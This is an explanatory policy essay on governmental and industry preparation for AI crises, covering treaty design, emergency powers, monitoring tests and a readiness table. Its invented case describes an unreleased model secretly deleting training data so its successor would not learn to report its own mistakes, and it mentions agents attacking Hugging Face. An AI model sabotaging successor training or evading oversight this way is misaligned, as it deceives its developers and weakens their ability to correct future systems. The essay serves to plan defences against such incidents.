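Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to draft AI treaties in separate parts, so that negotiators can pick the ones that fit the crisis. Governments would also give AI security institutes a formal role in emergencies and prepare emergency powers with clear triggers and judicial limits. Developers would build shutdown controls into their systems. Experts from allied countries would help diagnose incidents, and governments would practise explaining them jointly, because a public argument over blame could delay the rest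 of the response.

In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, Chorev and Predd (2025) also urge planning for a crisis, since leaders rarely choose which problems they face. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, for example, George W. Bush reversed his plan to reduce America's commitments abroad.

The summer of 2026 was a small test of the theory. Within ten weeks of OpenAI disclosing its agents' attack on Hugging Face, the leading American companies signed the White House Accord, and the American and Chinese governments announced an incident channel. Neither measure limits AI development. This is roughly what one would expect from the Chatham House conditions, because the harm was modest and American companies had caused it. The evidence is weak, though, because the two governments had already begun discussing AI safety in May.

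### The danger of waiting

Wilkinson and colleagues call their approach "explicitly second-best" and don't advise anyone to wait for a disaster. An AI crisis might also be one from which nobody recovers. Suppose each serious crisis has a 10% chance of being irreversible, 30% of the others lead to effective limits, and the rest change nothing. The chance that an irreversible crisis comes before effective limits is:

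0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.30) ≈ 27%

If preparation doubled the share of recoverable crises that led to limits, the risk would fall to 16%. Even perfect preparation would leave a 10% risk, because the first crisis might be the irreversible one. The actual risk could be higher, since later crises would involve more capable models.

A recoverable crisis can also produce the wrong rules. IFP worries that a frightened public would support crude measures such as a ban on new data centres, which would block both useful and dangerous AI. After a large cyberattack, governments might tighten cybersecurity but leave automated research unregulated.

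Governments and companies should therefore put in place, before a crisis, whatever they would need to survive it. This includes security for model weights, monitoring of internal models and a legal power to stop a project. Foreign inspections and limits on research are less likely to win support before a crisis, but negotiators can still draft the agreements in advance.

### An invented case

The companies and events in this case are invented. Developer A, an American company, uses an unreleased model to prepare training data for the model's successor. Developer B, also American, is four months behind, and the leading Chinese developer is eight months behind. On Monday 1 March 2027, an embedded evaluator finds that A's model, without being asked, has been deleting examples that would teach the successor to report its own mistakes.

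| Date | With a complete system | With the institutions of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0, 1 March | The evaluator calls a halt. Staff pause the successor's training, isolate the model and save the records, and a government institute automatically receives a copy of the alert | The evaluator can only ask A to stop |
| Day 1, 2 March | A's security staff confirm the deletions. B, Washington and Beijing receive a short notice | A may have no duty to tell anyone |
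| Day 7, 8 March | An independent panel votes to extend the halt | A decides alone whether to resume |
| Day 11, 12 March | Two teams that worked separately from the raw records confirm the danger | The evaluator reports, and A may require some redactions |
| Day 14, 15 March | The panel refuses permission to resume, and the government applies the same limit to B and asks Beijing to match it | No American official has a clear power to stop training or internal use |

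The panel has five members, none of them from A, and resuming requires four votes. Only two members vote to resume. The successor's training and the model's use in research stay stopped until A can show that it has repaired the data and would detect another attempt. Customers keep using A's released models. If the chance that the danger is real is 77%, as it was after two independent checks in the earlier example, there is a 23% chance that A has lost time over a danger that isn't real.

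B must first search its own records for similar deletions. From 15 March, it may not train a model as capable as A's until it passes the same checks. China receives the same technical warning and a request to hold its leading developer to the same limit, with inspectors rerunning samples of the work in both countries. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues gives a government 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to explain itself. On that schedule, China's full reply to the notice of 2 March would be due by 7 March.

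Without these requests, B would reach the same point around 1 July at its current speed, and the Chinese developer around 1 November. Stopping A alone therefore delays the danger by four months, and stopping both American companies delays it by eight.

With the institutions of December 2026, the first day might still go well at Anthropic or OpenAI, which have both let evaluators in and paused training before. At a developer without embedded evaluators, perhaps no independent observer would see the deletions.

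The case becomes much weaker once A has to tell others. IFP thinks neither California's nor New York's law would have required OpenAI to disclose the Hugging Face attack, and A's model has not even left the company's servers. If California's law did apply, its usual 15-day deadline would expire on 16 March, a day after the complete system would have decided.

The system would most likely fail when someone had to order A or B to stop. A might pause voluntarily, but B would have no duty to follow, and lawyers might advise both against discussing when to resume. The incident channel could carry a warning to Beijing if it had staff by then, but nobody has agreed that a case like this counts as an incident. American inspectors also have no right to check what China does next.

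A complete system could fail too. China might refuse, the evaluator might find the deletions only after A had trained the successor, or thieves might already have copied the model. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends that governments strengthen protection for weights and algorithmic techniques. That protection would have to be in place well before day 0.

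### Measuring readiness

The cheapest test is a tabletop exercise, in which officials and company staff talk through a case like this one. It quickly shows whether two agencies both think they are in charge, or neither does. But people who know nothing is at stake may make braver decisions than they would in a real emergency, so developers should also hold live drills in which staff stop a real training run and then restart it.

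Planted violations test whether anyone notices a problem. For example, an inspector could hide a forbidden training job among a data centre's ordinary work and tell only a few people. IFP proposes a contest on this principle, in which each team would get a small cluster of chips and make mock agreements with the other teams about how to use it. Teams would win prizes for cheating undetected or for proving that another team had cheated.

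Showing that monitoring is reliable takes many such tests. If monitors catch all 29 of 29 planted violations, their operators can be 95% confident of catching at least 90% of similar ones. To show a 99% rate with the same confidence, they would have to catch 299 out of 299. Even then, a real cheat may use a method that no tester thought of, so the largest prizes should go to new methods.

Drills should also measure the time from the planted event to the alert, from the alert to the first human response, and from that response to the stop. The slowest times matter more than the average, which can hide a delay that would matter in an emergency. If nine drills take 20 minutes each and one takes ten hours, the average is only 78 minutes.

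Some exercises should run from the first alert to the final stop, because the whole system can fail often even when each part usually works. If detection, reporting, assessment, decision and shutdown each work 90% of the time, independently of one another, all five work together only 59% of the time. Making one of them perfect raises this to 66%, while bringing all five to 98% raises it to 90%. Test messages to another government should be announced in advance, even if other tests are a surprise, because an unannounced fake warning could start a real crisis.

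The table shows where each function stands in early December 2026.

| Function | What exists | What is promised or proposed | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a danger | Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI | Outside auditors at six companies by 31 December | A legal right of access to every frontier developer |
| Reporting it | Incident laws in California and the EU | New York's law from January, and a federal bill with a 72-hour deadline | A clear duty to report dangerous internal behaviour before it causes harm |
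| Deciding | Government institutes that test models | Minimum standards for companies' internal controls by 31 January | An independent body with the power to decide and a deadline |
| Stopping a project | Voluntary pauses, and EU powers over models on its market | Speed limits in law, which Amodei proposes | Clear powers over training and internal use |
| Holding rivals back | Companies' own policies | Common capability limits, which OpenAI proposes | Agreed numbers and a penalty |
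| Warning another state | Military crisis lines | A US–China channel for AI incidents | A definition of an incident, and named staff |
| Checking another state | Spies, satellites and small pilots of monitoring equipment | Joint work by researchers | Inspection rights, and equipment proven at full scale |

Officials should count a promise as kept only after testing it in a drill. For instance, the promise to set up an incident channel would count as kept once a duty officer in Beijing and an American officer had each acknowledged an agreed test message in the middle of the night.
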